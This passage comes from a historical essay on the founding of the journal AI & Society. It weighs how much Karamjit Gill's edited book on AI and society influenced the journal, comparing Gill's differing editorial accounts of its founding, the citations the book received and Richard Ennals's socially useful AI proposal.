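The early citations that can be traced come from Gill's own circle. Besides Ennals's review, the *Editorial* (1992) in *AI & Society* cites the book. It has only four references, each to a book edited or co-edited by someone Gill counts among the journal's founders: Gill himself, Göranzon, Negrotti and Rosenbrock. So the group still saw the collection as one of its own basic works six years later, but this doesn't show that anyone else was reading it.

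The later citations are narrower. Gill cites the book as a reference for the 1983 conference, and Ennals cites it in 2020 for his own chapter. Neither discusses any other contributor's arguments, which would have been the easiest way to learn who the others were.

Among outsiders, Richard Rosenberg, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, did not cite the book in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988), although his survey covered many of the same topics. He worried that people would mistake the knowledge in an expert system for everything worth knowing about its subject. He thought that in fields where specialists disagree, the spread of such systems could limit diversity and impose "the equivalent of a state religion".

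Rosenberg also gave the case for them. They could bring specialist knowledge to remote places in an emergency, and one eminent physician was putting a lifetime's experience into a program because he thought nothing else would preserve it in a useful form. Rosenberg ended by urging AI researchers to tell the public what their work might lead to.

His bibliography includes an article from the first issue of *AI & Society* but not Gill's book, although Wiley published both that book and his own textbook in the same year. One missing reference proves little, but it fits with the journal having reached people whom the book had not. Citation indexes cover books of the 1980s poorly, so there may well be other citations.

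### How the journal began

Gill's fullest account is in his 2016 editorial in honour of Cooley. Gill spent 1985–86 at the Greater London Enterprise Board. Cooley had headed its technology division since 1981 and had set up Technology Networks, which connected universities with trade unions and community organisations. He introduced Gill to European researchers, including Rosenbrock and Rauner, and sponsored a research visit to the United States.

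Cooley also put Gill in touch with Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a warning against handing human judgement over to computers. Weizenbaum introduced Gill to Marvin Minsky and several others. Gill then gave a seminar at the MIT Media Lab, organised by Bob Lawler, and the idea of an international journal on "Knowledge and Society" took shape there.

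Weizenbaum and Minsky both supported a journal based in Europe. Minsky's support is a little surprising, because he was one of the best-known champions of the kind of AI whose claims were later questioned in the journal.

Back in London, Cooley agreed to help, with a focus on human-centred technology. Gill approached several publishers, and Springer accepted. Jamie Cameron, who had been at Wiley when it published Gill's book, had moved to Springer to set up its London office. He liked the idea of starting there with a new journal and suggested the title *AI & Society*.

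Gill goes further back in another editorial, *Transformative engagement* (2016). He begins with his 1981 theatre project, which explains why he cared about the subject but not why he started a journal, and recalls that somebody at the 1983 conference suggested a humanistic forum on AI. The two accounts are compatible if the forum was a general hope and the journal was one way to realise it. But the MIT version is better evidence about the journal, since in it Gill remembers the working title, the people who backed it and how it found a publisher.

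He also gives different dates for the journal's launch. In the Cooley editorial he writes that Springer launched it in July 1986. In *Transformative engagement* he says it was founded that month but launched in 1987, at a workshop in Seattle that Terry Winograd and Doug Schuler hosted. The second version must be closer, because the first issue, which includes Ennals's article on socially useful AI, is dated July 1987. The founders probably agreed on the journal in 1986 and took a year to gather articles for it.

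In one editorial, Gill says the journal concentrated on human-centred systems in its first decade and on machine intelligence afterwards. In the other, he gives the opposite order. The 1988 volume has plenty of both, so perhaps neither summary is very reliable.

Besides attributing the title to Cameron's suggestion, he connects it with a time when AI's "high priests" were making exaggerated claims and many politicians were denying that there was such a thing as society. Margaret Thatcher's remark to that effect appeared in the autumn of 1987, after the first issue. Other politicians may have said similar things earlier, but the title seems to have taken on this meaning later.

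### What carried over from the book

The strongest link between the book and the journal is Cameron, who knew Gill's work because Wiley had published it, and who then helped the journal find a publisher. Gill calls this a coincidence, and the journal might have found another publisher, but this is one specific way the book could have made a difference.

The Swedish connection is also fairly good evidence of the book's influence. Gill recalls that the attention to tacit knowledge in the book and the journal brought Göranzon and Josefson to Brighton. They were leading a European research network on language, culture and AI, and were planning a conference on the same theme. Gill, Cooley, Ennals and several other founders took part in the conference, held in Stockholm in 1988. This is the only account of anyone reading the book and acting on it.

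However, in *Transformative engagement* Gill lists Göranzon among the people who founded the journal in July 1986, a year before its first issue. If that is right, only the book could have attracted him. More likely, the list includes people who joined later, in which case nobody can separate the book's effect from the journal's.

The book and the journal share fewer confirmed contributors than it first appears. Gill and Ennals wrote for the book and helped found the journal. Ardigò, who had come to the 1983 conference, published an article on AI and sociology in the 1988 volume, and Satinder Gill published one there on two traditions in AI. Their articles connect the journal with the conference but not clearly with the book, because no citation has confirmed that either of them wrote a chapter for it.

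Shared themes are even weaker evidence, because many people were writing about expert systems in those years. The 1988 volume included Kjell Johannessen on rule-following and tacit knowledge, and Brian Bloomfield on expert systems and human knowledge. According to dblp, the 1989 articles covered expert systems in medicine and education, and one by Joseph Cannataci dealt with legal liability, which is close to Ennals's question about who is to blame when a medical system is defective. All of these subjects would have suited Gill's book, but Rosenberg, in Vancouver, had arrived at several of the same worries, citing Hubert Dreyfus and Weizenbaum.

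The AI for Society Club took its name and purpose from the conferences and the book. Ennals described it in his review as "a visible focus for practical and socially useful activities", so it was the founders' most direct attempt to produce the examples he had found lacking. He called it "recently established" in about 1989, whereas Gill, writing for the founding editors in *A tribute to Richard Ennals*, dates it to the founding of the journal. Neither names a project the club completed.

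Gill credits the journal with helping to bring together later research networks between Europe and Japan and between Europe and India. He, Cooley and some of their colleagues took part, but he does not link the networks to the book.

### How its founders remember it

The journal *AI & Society* has long since become more prominent than the book. The Queensland University of Technology's *Announcement* of a new associate editor places it in the top 10% of journals in its discipline. Most of the recollections of the book appear in the journal's editorials, so they come from people with a reason to present the book and the journal as one continuous story.

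Even so, Gill makes modest claims for his collection. He gives it three sentences in the Cooley editorial, two leading up to Cameron's move to Springer and one about the visit from Göranzon and Josefson. In *Transformative engagement*, he lists *Architect or Bee?*, Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* and a book by Rosenbrock as the writings on which the journal's central ideas rest, but doesn't include his own collection.

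At the start of the coronavirus pandemic, Ennals returned to the proposal in his chapter and wrote that the chapter's principles "remain valid". He recalled that the health programme was meant not only to treat illness but also to bring the whole population into contact with computers in a benevolent setting, and so narrow the division between "haves" and "have nots" in both health and computer literacy.

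He admitted that it had become harder to rely on AI researchers' idealism, because they could now command astronomical salaries and move between research centres like football stars. He thought there were still enough dedicated people to try. He stood by the plan in his column, but offered no results from the intervening 34 years to show whether it would have worked.

Gill's 2025 tribute to Ennals repeats much of the health proposal and calls him a "purveyor of socially useful AI". It also criticises the knowledge engineers of the 1980s. Gill writes that they approached unfamiliar users with too much confidence, and that there was a false assumption that one perfect language could hold what experts knew and make the experts unnecessary. He says that explicit knowledge could be put into a computer, but that tacit knowledge presents "major problems".

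This describes well what went wrong with expert systems. It is harder to apply to the language models Gill mentions at the start of the tribute, because nobody writes out their knowledge as rules. The models learn from examples, as Michie had wanted programs to do, and may pick up some of what experts cannot put into words.

Gill also imagines relaunching the AI for Society Club. He suggests that this time its members could start with sound descriptions of problems in society, choose suitable tools, and reflect on what happened when they used them. They could look up example cases in reference works that the first club did not have. Ennals had asked for something similar in about 1989, and Gill was still describing it as something to be done. Gill mentions *AI For Society* as one of the two places where Ennals published the health initiative, but his reference list includes only the other,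 *Star Wars*.
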